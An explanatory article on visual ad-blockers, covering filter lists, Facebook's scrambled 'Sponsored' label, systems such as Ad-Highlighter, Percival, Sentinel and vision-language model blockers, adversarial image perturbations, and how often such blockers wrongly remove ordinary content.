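# Attacks on visual ad-blockers and the wrongful removal of ordinary content

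## How ad-blocking works and why it turned to images

An ad-blocker is software, usually a browser extension, that removes advertisements from web pages. The earliest dates from 1996. The best-known ones today, such as Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin, compare the code and web addresses behind a page with long lists of known ads. A visual ad-blocker instead takes an image of all or part of the page as the browser draws it, and a model trained on examples classifies the image as showing an ad or not. Researchers also call this a "perceptual ad-blocker".

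The software can misjudge an image by leaving an ad in place or by removing something that isn't an ad, such as a news photograph or a friend's post. People can also cause either error deliberately by making small changes to an image. Who has the motive and ability to do this depends on who controls which part of a page.

### The parties and what each controls

*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré et al., 2018), a security analysis of visual ad-blockers, describes four parties to online advertising. The user runs the browser and so has final control over what appears on the screen. The publisher runs the website, writes the page's code and decides where the ads go. Publishers often hand those spaces to an ad network, a company that fills them with ads from many clients. The advertiser supplies the ad.

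Sites such as Facebook add a fifth party, the people who post content. Someone who uploads a photograph controls every pixel of it but almost none of the page around it. Facebook itself has two of the roles, since it both runs the site and delivers the ads.

Publishers, ad networks and advertisers all earn money from ads that people see, so they have a reason to get past ad-blockers. Tramèr and colleagues assume that publishers and ad networks obey advertising law and avoid harming their own visitors. The researchers do not assume this about advertisers, some of whom have used ad networks to spread malware, or about people who post content.

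### Filter lists

A filter list is a set of rules that block web addresses or hide page elements known to carry ads. Volunteers maintain the most prominent one, EasyList, and anyone may use it. *Beyond Filter Lists* (Topciu, 2025), a talk published by the ad-blocking company AdGuard, gives a simple example of each main type of rule.

The network rule `||evil-ads.com^` blocks every request a page makes to evil-ads.com or its subdomains, so the ad never loads.

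The hiding rule `example.com##.ad-banner` makes the blocker hide every element with the class name "ad-banner" on example.com. The browser may well have downloaded the ad, but the reader does not see it.

Hiding rules work on the DOM (document object model), the browser's internal tree of the elements that make up a page, such as headlines, pictures and boxes that can contain other elements. Programmers name many of these elements, mostly to control how they look, and a hiding rule uses such a name to find its target. EasyList has around 35,000 network rules, according to Google's *Content filtering*, a guide for browser extension developers, and more than 40% of the list's rules hide elements.

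Network rules are fast and work well against ads from a separate company's servers, where most websites get their ads. They fail when the publisher delivers ads from its own address. The request for the ad then goes to the same place as the request for the article, and a rule that blocked both would break the site. Only hiding rules remain, and those depend on names that the publisher chooses and can quickly change.

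In *The Future of Ad Blocking*, Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017) trace the problem to filter lists using none of the features that people use to recognise an ad. Filter lists depend on addresses and class names, which readers don't see, so a publisher can change all of them without any reader noticing.

### Facebook and the word "Sponsored"

Facebook places ads among the posts in a user's news feed and loads them from its own servers, so network rules are of little use against them. On 9 August 2016, the company announced that it had changed the code of its ads to make them hard to tell from ordinary posts. According to Fortune (2016), the EasyList volunteers had a working rule again two days later. Facebook then changed its code again, and after a few more changes on both sides, Adblock Plus conceded on its blog that sponsored posts were getting through.

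Storey and colleagues explain that the volunteers were stuck because the hiding rules of the time could select an element by its own names and the names of the elements around it, but never by what it contained. Facebook arranged the DOM so that the outer box of an ad looked just like that of any other post, and moved every difference inside. A rule could find the detail that identified an ad, but could not hide the post that enclosed it. The change contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, about $1 billion a year, while desktop use was declining.

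Filter authors later gained a richer rule language that let them hide a post based on the text inside it. The obvious text to look for was "Sponsored", the label Facebook puts on its ads, so Facebook scrambled the label. The BBC's *Facebook's hidden battle against ad-blockers* reported in 2018 that Facebook split the word into pieces of one or two letters and inserted extra letters that the page's styling hid. The label still appeared as "Sponsored" on the screen, but in the DOM it became "SpSonSsoSredS", with four surplus letters.

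For a while, filter authors searched for the scrambled string. One of them wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that this had worked for about two and a half months and then stopped. Filter authors also tried targeting a container named "feed_subtitle", but within two days Facebook had given it a long new name full of digits. *How Facebook Avoids Ad Blockers*, by the programmer Paulus, shows a version of the label with a random number of random invisible characters between its letters. No fixed rule can list every such combination. Facebook also hid the word "Sponsored" in the code of ordinary posts, so that a crude search for the word would remove those posts too.

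Sighted users noticed none of this, but it caused problems for people who use screen readers, programs that speak the text of a page aloud. The Markup's *Facebook rolls out news feed change that blocks watchdogs from gathering data* (2021) cites a finding by the news site Quartz that, for two years, visually impaired users had been unable to hear an intelligible label distinguishing sponsored posts from others.

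### The argument for using what people see

Storey and colleagues wrote in 2017, after Facebook's first change of code and before the reports of scrambled letters. They proposed that a blocker should ignore the code altogether and rely on what a person can see. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People must be able to recognise an ad as an ad. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, insists on this, and European Union directives contain similar requirements. Publishers and ad networks comply with ad disclosures, such as the word "Sponsored" or the small AdChoices logo that marks ads aimed at people by their browsing habits.
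2. Changing what people see is expensive for the publisher. A new disclosure standard needs approval across an industry, and a layout that keeps shifting distracts every visitor, including those who have no ad-blocker.
3. Software can find an ad from its visible signs alone.
4. So a blocker that uses only visible signs should escape the contest over page code.

The legal premise is sound, but a duty to disclose ads does not mean that every ad carries the same logo. Storey and colleagues sampled 183 ads from leading news sites and found that a little over 60% were part of the AdChoices programme. They also cite surveys in which large minorities of consumers could not reliably tell online ads from other content. This weakens their case less than it might seem to, because software can look for a logo whether or not most people know what it means. They acknowledge that it would be a bigger problem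 if each publisher used a different label.

Facebook's experience supports the claim about cost. The company repeatedly rewrote the code behind its ad label, but the label looked the same to sighted people. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Can't Win Against Ad Blockers, and Here's the Proof* reported that Arvind Narayanan, one of Storey's co-authors, had concluded from this that Facebook could not win. The group also released a free browser extension that highlighted ads without removing them, and it soon had about 30,000 users.

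But the extension was only partly visual. On Facebook, it found boxes of about the right width and searched them for the text "Sponsored" and a link to the company's page about ads. uBlock Origin also adopted the label search. Searching the DOM for a label still means reading code, and Facebook defeated such searches by scrambling that code without changing what people saw. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a blocker avoids the contest over code only if it classifies the rendered page, the picture shown on the screen.

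Visual ad-blocking therefore depends entirely on software being able to recognise ads by sight, the premise with the least evidence behind it. Storey and colleagues claimed that a blocker of their type would catch every ad under a given disclosure standard, provided the standard was unambiguous and advertisers followed it. They foresaw that a publisher might draw the label as a noisy image that people can read and software cannot, or might trick the blocker into treating other content as ads. They expected such tricks to hurt usability, and they left the method's resilience "to be tested in practice". When Tramèr and colleagues tested it, they found changes to images that people hardly notice but that completely mislead the software. They think visual detection replaces the contest over code with one over images, in which the blocker is probably the weaker side.

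### Errors and adversarial examples

A false negative is an ad that the model fails to label as an ad. For example, a blocker makes this error when it leaves a shoe company's paid post in the feed because the post looks like a friend's snapshot from a hiking trip.

A false positive is content that the model labels as an ad when it isn't one. Suppose a café owner posts a photograph of the day's menu to a neighbourhood group, with the prices in large letters. Nobody paid for the post, but the model labels it an ad because it resembles a promotion. If the blocker then hides the photograph, that is a wrongful removal.

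Both mistakes can happen by accident, but someone can also cause them deliberately with an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The shoe company could take an ad that the blocker catches every time, then brighten some pixels and darken others by amounts too small for a customer to notice. The blocker would then let the ad through. The same technique can make the model mistake a harmless picture for an ad.

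Tramèr and colleagues write the altered image as x̂ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the perturbation, or the change added to it. The attacker looks for a small δ that lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. They measure the size of δ in two ways. The first is the largest change to any single pixel, ‖δ‖∞, which must not exceed a cap ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, no pixel's brightness may rise or fall by more than 4. The second is the Euclidean length of δ, ‖δ‖₂, which combines the changes across the whole image and so allows a few larger ones if the rest are tiny.

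Ad-blockers make this search unusually easy. They run on the user's own computer, so anyone can download one and study its model before attacking it. An attack by someone who has the model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) is called a white-box attack.

### Where ad-blocking stands in late 2026

Ad-blockers still rely mainly on filter lists. uBlock Origin uses EasyList and several similar lists by default. Topciu reviewed attempts since 2019 to replace such lists with machine learning and found that none had become widely used. The lists are very good and volunteers maintain them for free, while training data costs money and attackers can fool specialised models.

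Visual blocking exists in small products and prototypes. Topciu built one prototype, partly because of Facebook's scrambled label. It sends a screenshot of a post to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model then checks whether the post fits a description. In the trial, it checked whether posts were about politics. The answers were very accurate but took 10 to 15 seconds, too long for someone scrolling through a feed.

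In August 2026 the developers of uBlock Origin announced that they would spend no more time on Facebook's ads, according to AfterDawn's *uBlock Origin gives up* (2026), though volunteers may continue. *uBlock Origin gives up on playing whac-a-mole with Facebook ads* (Brinkmann, 2026) describes a small team working against Meta, which has billions to spend. Ten years on, Storey and colleagues seem to have been right that rules that depend on page code are weak, but this doesn't settle whether images are the remedy.

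Google has restricted what extensions can do in its Chrome browser. Under the old extension format, Manifest V2, a blocker could intercept each network request and run its own code to decide how to handle it. Under Manifest V3, an ordinary extension gives Chrome a set of rules and Chrome applies them, so the extension can block requests without seeing their content, as Google's *chrome.declarativeNetRequest* explains. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome 138 disabled the old extensions for ordinary users in July 2025, Chrome 139 ended the exemption for businesses, and Google removed the last of the old extensions from its store, including uBlock Origin, on 31 August 2026. uBlock Origin remains available for Firefox. Microsoft plans to complete the same change for consumers in its Edge browser by the end of 2026.

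Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024) lists security, privacy and performance among the reasons for the change. Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) predicted that the change would remove effective ad-blocking from Chrome. Google's published limits make that look exaggerated. If only one blocking extension is installed, it may bundle up to 330,000 network rules, more than nine times as many as EasyList contains, and add 30,000 more while running. It may also fetch new hiding rules from its own server at any time. However, it can no longer use its own code to decide how to handle each request unless an employer or school installed it.

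A visual ad-blocker loses less because it acts on content that has already loaded, but it has difficulty capturing an image of the page in Chrome. Topciu found that the standard screenshot function captures only the part of the page in view, and that Chrome limits how many screenshots an extension may take per second. An alternative method captures the rest of the page but makes the screen flicker.

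## What a visual ad-blocker looks at and what it removes

Visual ad-blockers capture different amounts of a page depending on their design. Some need only a logo a few dozen pixels wide, while others need a picture of the whole screen. The design also determines how much of the page disappears after a false positive and who can influence the model, since anyone who controls part of the image can affect the result.

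Tramèr and colleagues fit all these designs into one pipeline. Before release, the developers train a model on labelled examples from the web or, for simpler methods, collect reference pictures to compare against. Each time the user opens a page, the blocker then works in three steps:

1. It cuts the page into pieces, such as individual images.
2. It classifies each piece as an ad or not an ad.
3. It acts on the page, usually by deleting or covering the ads it has found.

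A visual ad-blocker doesn't always remove the same part of the page that its model classifies. It can recognise a small logo and then remove the much larger box around it. Some blockers give the model the whole page at once instead of first dividing it into pieces.

A visual blocker works after the browser has downloaded the ad, so it saves no data and, unlike a network rule, doesn't stop ad companies from tracking the user. But it is harder to detect, because the website's server receives the same requests as it would from a visitor without an ad-blocker. Scripts running on the page may still detect that an ad has been removed, though.

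### Searching for a logo

Ad-Highlighter, an extension that Storey and colleagues released in 2017, was element-based, meaning that it picked out elements of the page's code that might be an ad disclosure and checked each one. It searched mainly for text on Facebook and for the AdChoices logo on other sites. Companies usually place this logo in the top right corner of an ad.

The extension collected every image that the page inserted with an HTML img tag and compared each one with 12 reference pictures of the logo. Exact matching would have missed most logos, because companies draw the logo in many slightly different ways. When Tramèr and colleagues searched ten news sites for exact copies of the 12 pictures, they missed 33 of 41 logos.

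Ad-Highlighter used average hashing instead. This method reduces each picture to a string of ones and zeros, so that similar pictures get similar strings:

1. Shrink the picture to a small fixed size.
2. Calculate the mean brightness of the pixels that remain.
3. Go through the pixels in order, writing 1 for each pixel brighter than the mean and 0 for each of the others.
4. Do the same for the reference logo and count the positions at which the two strings differ. This count is called the Hamming distance.
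5. If the distance is small enough, treat the picture as the logo.

As a simplified example, suppose shrinking leaves only four pixels, with brightness values of 200, 40, 60 and 180. Their mean is 120, so the string is 1001. A copy with every pixel 10 steps brighter has a mean of 130 and the same string. Another picture, with values of 210, 50, 150 and 170, has a mean of 145 and the string 1011, which differs from the first string in one position, so the distance between them is 1.

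The method tolerates changes in overall brightness because the mean shifts with the pixel values. It also discards almost all the detail, so an unrelated picture will match if its light and dark areas fall in the same places.

Some versions of the logo include the word "AdChoices", which Ad-Highlighter could detect with Tesseract, an open-source program that reads text in images. Such programs misread letters, so the extension accepted any text within four edits of "AdChoices", where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter. That is generous for a nine-letter word, and "Voices", a plausible section heading on a news site, would pass. Text recognition was also slow, taking about a tenth of a second per image and 14 seconds in total on some sites, and Ad-Highlighter left it off by default.

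After finding a logo, the extension located the iframe around it. An iframe displays one web page inside another, and ad networks often use one to deliver an ad from their own servers. The released extension only marked the frame. MIT Technology Review reported that an earlier version for Facebook greyed out each ad and wrote "THIS IS AN AD" over it. A blocker built the same way would remove the frame and everything in it after examining only the logo.

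The ad network normally supplies the AdChoices logo, so it controls the pixels that the ad-blocker uses to identify an ad. The publisher can't edit a frame that comes from another company's server. It can add its own label outside the frame, but a search for the AdChoices logo would miss that label.

A more basic weakness of the design is that an image file may look different from what appears on the screen. CNN's website, for example, kept several logos in a single file and used styling to display one at a time. Websites do this to reduce the number of downloads, but it defeated Ad-Highlighter, which compared the whole file with a picture of one logo. Google's AdChoices logo caused the opposite problem, because the browser assembled it from two separate pieces. Tramèr and colleagues add that a publisher could overload the blocker with many dummy images, preventing it from finding the real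 logos.

### Classifying images as the browser decodes them

Din, Tigas and colleagues (2019), in *PERCIVAL*, moved the check into the browser by building a neural network into Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and Brave, a browser with its own ad-blocker. Their system, Percival, classifies each image as an ad or not an ad by its general appearance, so it doesn't need a logo.

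How a browser draws an image determines what Percival receives. The browser first reads the page's code, builds the DOM and works out where everything belongs on the screen. It then prepares a list of drawing instructions. When an instruction calls for an image, the browser decodes the compressed file, such as a JPEG, into a grid of pixels and stores them in a memory buffer. Finally, it draws those pixels on the screen at the right size, with any cropping, transparency and overlapping elements the page's styling requires.

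Percival runs after the browser decodes an image and before it draws it. It reads the pixels in the buffer, scales the image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to the network. If the network classifies the image as an ad, Percival clears the buffer and the browser has nothing to draw. The browser can then close the gap or put another picture there.

At this point the browser has worked out the page's styling but hasn't yet applied it to the image. If a publisher laid a nearly transparent pattern over the whole page, the pattern would appear in a screenshot but wouldn't change the pixels in Percival's buffer. How the page loads the image also makes little difference, because image tags, background images and images inserted by a script all go through the same decoding step. The exception is a picture that a script draws pixel by pixel, which never passes through the decoder.

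Percival's position also has a drawback, because many ads consist of several layers. A car ad, for example, may have a slogan and price as ordinary text over a photograph. Percival receives only the photograph, so if it removes that, the slogan and price stay on the page with nothing behind them. Din and colleagues call this rare and suggest that the browser could remember which element held the photograph and hide the whole element on the next visit. To save time, Percival also lets through every image smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.

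Speed was the main obstacle to putting a neural network in this position, since any delay holds up drawing the page. The researchers started with SqueezeNet, a small image-classification network, and removed its less important layers. The resulting network takes up 1.76 MB, or 3.2 MB in the less compact format the browser uses, and classifies an image in about 11 milliseconds. In Chromium, it added a median of 178 milliseconds to page display time, an increase of less than 5%.

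Percival can also classify images in the background while the browser draws them. On a test page with 100 images, this cut the added delay in Chromium from 120 milliseconds to 6. The user may then see an ad briefly before it disappears, as would a legitimate photograph mistaken for an ad.

To build their training set, the researchers first used EasyList to label about 2,000 ads and about 2,000 other images. They trained a network on these, used it to label images from a new crawl of the web, and trained again on the larger collection. After eight rounds over four months, they had 63,000 images, half of them ads.

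They also made heat maps showing which parts of an image most affected the result. When an ad contained an AdChoices logo, the network responded to the logo. Otherwise it responded to the outlines of text or to features of the product, such as the wheels of a car. Wheels are fair evidence of a car ad, but they also appear in news photographs of traffic jams.

Percival classifies each image file separately. Whoever supplies a file therefore controls everything Percival receives when it classifies that file, but cannot affect the result for anyone else's image. The supplier may be an advertiser, a newspaper's picture desk or someone posting a holiday photograph.

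Tramèr and colleagues group Percival with another design, which takes a screenshot of each iframe. The model receives the finished ad, including any text over the photograph, and the blocker removes the whole frame if the model classifies it as an ad. However, this lets styling inside the frame alter the image the model receives. The blocker also misses any ad outside an iframe, and it has to distinguish ads from the videos and other ordinary content that publishers put in iframes.

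### Finding ads in a picture of the whole page

A page-based blocker looks for ads in a screenshot of the page and ignores the code. Adblock Plus announced one called Sentinel in June 2018. Woolford (2018), in *Sentinel is Online*, invited users to send a chatbot screenshots of their Facebook feeds with the ads included. Sentinel would try to mark the ads, and the developers would keep the image for training if the user agreed.

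Sentinel was an object detector, a model that labels each object it finds in a picture and gives its position as a bounding box, a rectangle defined by its location, width and height. An ordinary image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, which is little use when the picture contains a headline, six posts and two ads.

Sentinel used a detector called YOLOv3. The name stands for "you only look once", because the network processes the picture in a single pass and produces all its boxes together. The version that Tramèr and colleagues tested first shrinks the screenshot to 416 by 416 pixels. The network divides this image into three grids, with 13, 26 and 52 cells along each side, so that it can find objects of different sizes. It proposes three boxes for every cell:

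3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 boxes

Nearly all of these boxes are useless, so the network gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. The blocker keeps only the boxes that score above a confidence threshold, here 0.5. If a box around a shoe ad scores 0.83 and a box around a friend's photograph scores 0.46, the blocker removes only the shoe ad. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would remove the photograph too. When several boxes cover the same ad, detectors of this kind usually keep only the highest-scoring one.

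The network uses the whole screenshot to score each box. This makes it faster and more accurate, since a picture's surroundings often help identify it. The score for one part of the page can therefore depend on pixels in another part, which may belong to someone else. A screenshot of a Facebook feed contains pixels from Facebook, several advertisers and everyone whose posts are on the screen, and any of those pixels can affect the score of any box.

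Adblock Plus didn't release its trained network, so Tramèr and colleagues trained their own copy with the same design. They had trouble collecting enough Facebook screenshots, so they used news sites from the G20 countries instead. A program used filter lists to find the ads on each page and replaced them with coloured rectangles. The researchers discarded pages where the lists had missed an ad or broken the layout. They then filled the rectangles with ads from a collection of about 64,000, which let them make many labelled screenshots from one page. Their training set had 2,901 screenshots, about 300 of them without ads.

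This copy is a limited guide to how Sentinel works. When the researchers examined which pixels most affected the copy's output, they found that it relied mainly on the layout around an ad and much less on the ad itself. Layout is a useful cue on a news site, where ads tend to occupy the same few positions. Facebook's ads look much like the posts around them, so the researchers doubt that Sentinel could have learned the same shortcut.

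Adblock Plus used filter lists to label screenshots for Sentinel, and Din and colleagues used EasyList to start training Percival. Both visual blockers therefore got their first definition of an ad from filter-list rules, though they may generalise beyond those labels.

Once the detector has produced its boxes, the blocker can cover each one with a blank rectangle. This hides exactly the marked area, including the edge of a neighbouring article if the box is too large. The blocker can instead use the browser to find the element at a given point inside the box, then remove it. This gives a cleaner result when the element is the whole ad. But the browser returns whatever is on top at that point, which may be just a picture inside the ad or, if the box is badly placed, part of someone else's post. Removing an element also requires the blocker to use the page's code, which the detector does not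 need.

Sentinel doesn't seem to have led to a finished product. In *Shoot for the moon*, a talk on ad detection, Minhas and Hirehal said their team at eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, had found computer vision inefficient and switched to analysing HTML. eyeo's *Project Moonshot* describes the data for the new models as the entire website "without the images and videos". Size was part of the problem with the visual approach. Din and colleagues put Sentinel at more than 200 MB, which they considered too large for phones or ordinary computers.

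### Asking a vision-language model

With a vision-language model, a developer can instead classify an image by asking a question about it in plain English. The model needs little or no special training. *XBIDetective* (2025), a study of how websites differ between browsers, used such a model to answer yes-or-no questions about ads in screenshots of whole web pages. The answers were right 86% of the time, but a blocker would also need to know which part of the page to remove.

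Lois-Kleinner's *Every browser engine company builds on rented land. Vision-Language Ad Blocking doesn't* proposes a blocker that would use a vision-language model without the DOM, hiding rules or network rules. The two systems described in more detail still use the page's code to choose pieces of the page, then show the model pictures of those pieces.

TheGarageDev's *Minus-v0.1* is the 450-million-parameter model behind Minus, a free Chrome extension that grew out of a device for blocking television commercials. Its developers took a general vision-language model and trained it further on about 81,600 images from television and the web, until it would do little except answer the question "Is this an advertisement?"

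The extension takes screenshots of page elements, iframes and video frames. It gives each one to the model with the question and compares the model's scores for the two possible answers, "Yes" and "No". If these scores are *y* and *n*, the probability that the picture is an ad is

p(ad) = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)

With a score of 4.0 for "Yes" and 2.5 for "No", for example, the probability is about 0.82.

The threshold at which Minus acts on that number depends on where the picture came from. It is 0.60 for an iframe or a container that looks like an advertising slot, and 0.88 for an image on its own. The picture in the example would therefore be removed from an advertising slot but not from the middle of an article. The lower threshold is sensible because a picture in an advertising slot is more likely to be an ad, but it gives the publisher some influence over the outcome through the page's code.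 If a publisher puts an ordinary photograph, unaltered, in a container that resembles an advertising slot, Minus will remove it on weaker evidence.

The publisher also controls much of the model's input. A screenshot of an element includes its styling and anything on top of it, while Percival's buffer includes neither. When the model classifies an element as an ad, Minus covers it with a foreign-language flashcard that shows the model's confidence.

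Minus runs entirely on the user's computer, so no screenshot leaves it. Its files total about 430 MB, more than 100 times the size of Percival's in-browser network. The extension needs a browser that can run the model on the graphics processor.

Topciu's prototype for AdGuard lets the user decide what to remove. Its rules resemble ordinary hiding rules, with a description in words at the end. The Chrome Web Store's page for *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)*, the released version, gives this example:

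`img:contains-meaning-vision('product advertisement or sponsored content')`

The first part selects every image on the page. The second part is a description, and the model checks a screenshot of each image against it. The model can run on the user's own computer or on a company's servers. Topciu kept the first part because a web page has thousands of elements, and checking all of them would be slow and expensive. Somebody still has to write a rule that selects the right elements.

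Unlike the other blockers, the extension in Topciu's demonstrations on social media feeds blurred every post as soon as it appeared and only then used the model to check whether the post fit the description. The extension removed the blur from posts that didn't fit and left it on the rest, although the user could still choose to reveal a blurred post.

Blurring every post first prevents unwanted ones from flashing up while the model is working, but it also delays all the other posts. The prototype has a delay of 10 to 15 seconds, so a friend's photograph would stay blurred for that long even if the model classified it correctly. The extension is still a small experiment, and the store lists 159 users for the version of November 2025.

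## Legitimate content removed without any attack

Researchers have to decide what counts as an ad before they can measure how often a visual ad-blocker wrongly removes content when it is not under attack.

### What counts as an ad

After several discussions, mostly with website owners, EasyList's volunteers defined an ad as "the promotion of third party content in return for goods or services" in *The definition of "advert" and link exchange policy* (2011). Under this definition, a factual link isn't an ad because it doesn't promote anything, and neither is an independent review, which covers faults as well as merits. The payment need not be money, so a link that a web host demands in exchange for its services would count.

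By this definition, a removal is wrongful if the content promoted nothing, if it came from the website itself, or if the website received nothing for showing it. The last two conditions depend on ownership and payment, which often can't be determined from a picture.

A shoemaker's photograph of its boots in its own online shop is there to sell them, but it isn't an ad, and customers need to see it to shop. However, some retailers also sell places in their product listings to other companies. eyeo's *Understanding EasyList* explains that EasyList's authors responded by blocking these sponsored listings. The same photograph could therefore be an ordinary listing in one row of a large shop's website and an ad in the next.

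A newspaper's box promoting its own newsletter is also outside the definition. EasyList counts newsletters, magazine subscriptions and merchandise as self-promotion, which its rules do not target directly. AdGuard's *Search ads* defends a similar policy on the grounds that such promotions are rarely intrusive and often useful to the site's visitors. But AdGuard won't restore a site's own promotion if a general rule happens to block it, and its separate pop-up filter does block newsletter sign-up forms. Donation appeals cause similar arguments. EasyList describes an "almost annual contention" over Wikipedia's fundraising banners.

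A cookie notice isn't an ad, because it promotes nothing. AdGuard classes it as an annoyance and offers an optional filter for it. Many readers would be glad to lose the notice, but some websites don't fully work until the user responds to it. AdGuard's filter responds automatically on those sites, while a visual blocker that only covers the notice gives no response.

A newspaper article about misleading car ads might include a screenshot of one. The newspaper earns nothing by showing the screenshot, but the pixels may be identical to those of the real ad. TheGarageDev acknowledges that Minus can give such a picture a high score. Din and colleagues encountered the same problem when they searched Google Images for "Advertisement" with Percival switched on. It blocked 96 of the first 100 pictures, and they counted no false positives and four missed ads. Presumably few of those pictures were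 paid placements, so most of the 96 would be wrongful removals by EasyList's definition.

A paid article has the opposite problem, because it is an ad that looks like journalism. In 2013 The Atlantic published a flattering story about the leader of the Church of Scientology in its usual article format, and the story later turned out to be a sponsored post. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues call such an article an advertorial in *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026). European Union law treats an advertorial as a misleading practice if the payment isn't clear to the reader. The Federal Trade Commission applies its rules on deception to all "native advertising", or ads that resemble the material around them.

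Under EasyList's definition, an ad-blocker should remove a paid article even if it looks exactly like the news, and leaving it in place is a false negative. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found ads leading to deceptive advertorials on about one in three of the news sites they studied. The advertorials often had their disclosure in small or faint type. The study covered only outside pages that readers reach by clicking an ad, so its figure doesn't include articles like The Atlantic's.

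### Model error and disagreement

Some of these removals are model errors. If a blocker removes pictures of boots from the shoemaker's own online shop, nearly everyone who knows the facts will agree that it made a mistake. Better training can reduce such errors. Minus's developers included product photographs, cookie notices and websites' own promotions among their examples of non-ads, but they say the model still gets certain cookie notices wrong.

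If a sponsored boot listing and an ordinary one look alike, better training on the same pictures can't teach a model to tell them apart. People would agree on which one was the ad once they knew who had paid, but the model would need to get that information from outside the image, such as from a label beside it.

The newsletter box is a different case because two readers can know everything about it and still disagree about whether an ad-blocker should remove it. They disagree about what an ad-blocker is for, and improving its accuracy will not resolve that. *SINBAD* (2024), a paper on automatically detecting pages damaged by ad-blocking, describes the same difficulty as a "vague boundary" where some users may see a broken page and others a partly blocked ad.

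Published error rates usually combine all of this into one number. Someone has labelled each test image as an ad or not an ad, and every result that differs from its label counts as an error.

### Why rare ads make false positives costly

Most images on the web are not ads, so even a blocker with a low false alarm rate can wrongly remove many legitimate images. Suppose someone views 200 images in an evening, 10 of which are ads. A blocker that removes 98% of ads and wrongly flags 1% of other images would remove about 10 ads and 2 other images.

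- Ads removed: 10 × 0.98 = 9.8
- Other images removed: 190 × 0.01 = 1.9
- Precision: 9.8 / (9.8 + 1.9) ≈ 84%

If a model catches 99% of ads and wrongly flags 1% of other images, then in a set of 10 ads and 190 other images it will remove about 10 ads and 2 ordinary images. About one removal in six is wrong. With 100 ads and 100 other images, the same model would have a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of the images it removed would be ads. To reach 95% precision on the first set with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about 0.27% of the ordinary images.

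In general, if a share *s* of the images are ads, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

precision = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

As ads become rarer, *s* shrinks and precision falls, even though the model is no worse at judging any single image. Precision figures from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

Din and colleagues tested Percival on images from popular websites in several regions, after asking native speakers to label the ads. The published figures imply that Percival wrongly flagged about 20% of the ordinary Arabic images and about 4% of the ordinary Spanish ones. Its precision was still higher on the Arabic images (83.3%, compared with 76.8% on the Spanish ones) because ads made up 55% of the Arabic images and only 12% of the Spanish ones.

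Percival's precision was lowest in Korean, at 54.0%, so nearly half of the images it flagged there were not ads. That figure is doubtful, though, because combined with the reported recall and the number of ads, it implies an accuracy of about 90%, whereas the paper gives 76.9%.

### Seven classifiers on ten news sites

Tramèr and colleagues measured the ordinary errors of seven classifiers before attacking them. They used ten popular news sites, collecting all the small image files, a screenshot of every iframe, and screenshots of each site's front page and one article. Three classifiers searched the small images for the AdChoices logo, three classified frames, and one looked for ads in screenshots of whole pages.

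| Classifier | Task | False positives | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | Find logos among small images | 3 of 824 | 3 of 41 |
| SIFT | Find logos with text among small images | 2 of 824 | 0 of 17 |
| Text recognition | Find logos with text among small images | 0 of 824 | 1 of 17 |
| Logo detector | Find the logo in frames | 0 of 20 | 5 of 29 |
| Large ad classifier | Recognise ads in frames | 0 of 20 | 21 of 39 |
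| Percival | Recognise ads in large frames | 2 of 7 | 3 of 33 |
| Page-based detector | Find ads in page screenshots | 2 | 6 of 30 |

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, compares distinctive points, such as corners and edges, in two pictures. Average hashing, the method Ad-Highlighter used, falsely matched only 0.4% of the images that weren't logos. But it found just 38 real logos, so about 7% of its matches were wrong.

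The paper reports in its text that the frame-based classifiers had no false positives, but its table lists two in seven for Percival, which is one of them. The table is probably right, since Din and colleagues repeat that figure in their own paper. In any case, seven frames are too few to estimate an error rate. The 95% confidence interval for two errors in seven runs from about 4% to 71%. Even zero errors in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

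Tramèr and colleagues ran the test to check that the classifiers worked reasonably well before trying to fool them. They warn that the results are not comparable because each group worked on different material.

The page-based detector marked 26 places as ads, and 24 of them were ads, a precision of about 92%. It has no false alarm rate because a screenshot doesn't contain a fixed number of non-ads.

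The researchers also ran two larger tests of this detector, scoring it by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 if both are perfect. The detector scored 0.96 on 2,684 screenshots they had made in much the same way as its training data, but only 0.85 on 50 screenshots from ten websites that weren't in that data.

Its boxes also fitted the ads less well in the second test. They averaged 77% on the standard measure of fit, which is the area the box and the ad share divided by the total area they cover together. A box with that score that contains the whole ad is about 30% larger than the ad. A blocker that blanks out the box would hide part of a neighbouring headline or photograph, although the test would count the detection as correct.

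### Judging an ad by its surroundings

The weaker results on unfamiliar websites fit with this detector's reliance on the layout around ads. That reliance could also cause wrongful removals, because ordinary content can occupy the positions where ads usually appear. A newspaper with no ad for its right-hand column might fill the space with a link to one of its investigations. A model that relies on layout could flag that link because of its position, even if it doesn't look like an ad. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test this, and they called their inspection of the model preliminary.

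Percival receives only individual image files, so it can't make this mistake. Its errors come from how the images look. Din and colleagues also searched Google Images for "Obama", and Percival blocked 12 of the first 100 pictures, all of which they counted as false positives. For "iPhone", it blocked 76 pictures, and they counted 23 of those as false positives.

### Percival on Facebook

Din and colleagues also used Percival on Facebook for 35 days, the test that best shows how a visual blocker affects everyday browsing. Using two real accounts, each more than nine years old, they browsed the feed, friends' profiles and pages that interested them. They counted everything in the right-hand column and sponsored posts in the feed as ads, and everything else as ordinary content.

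The test included 354 ads and 1,830 other images. Percival blocked 248 of the ads, missed 106, and wrongly removed 68 of the other images. The paper reports 78.4% precision and 70.0% recall. For every 100 images, a user would lose about three ordinary ones and still see about five ads.

Percival judged 92% of all images correctly, but a blocker that never removed anything would have judged 84% correctly, because most of the images weren't ads.

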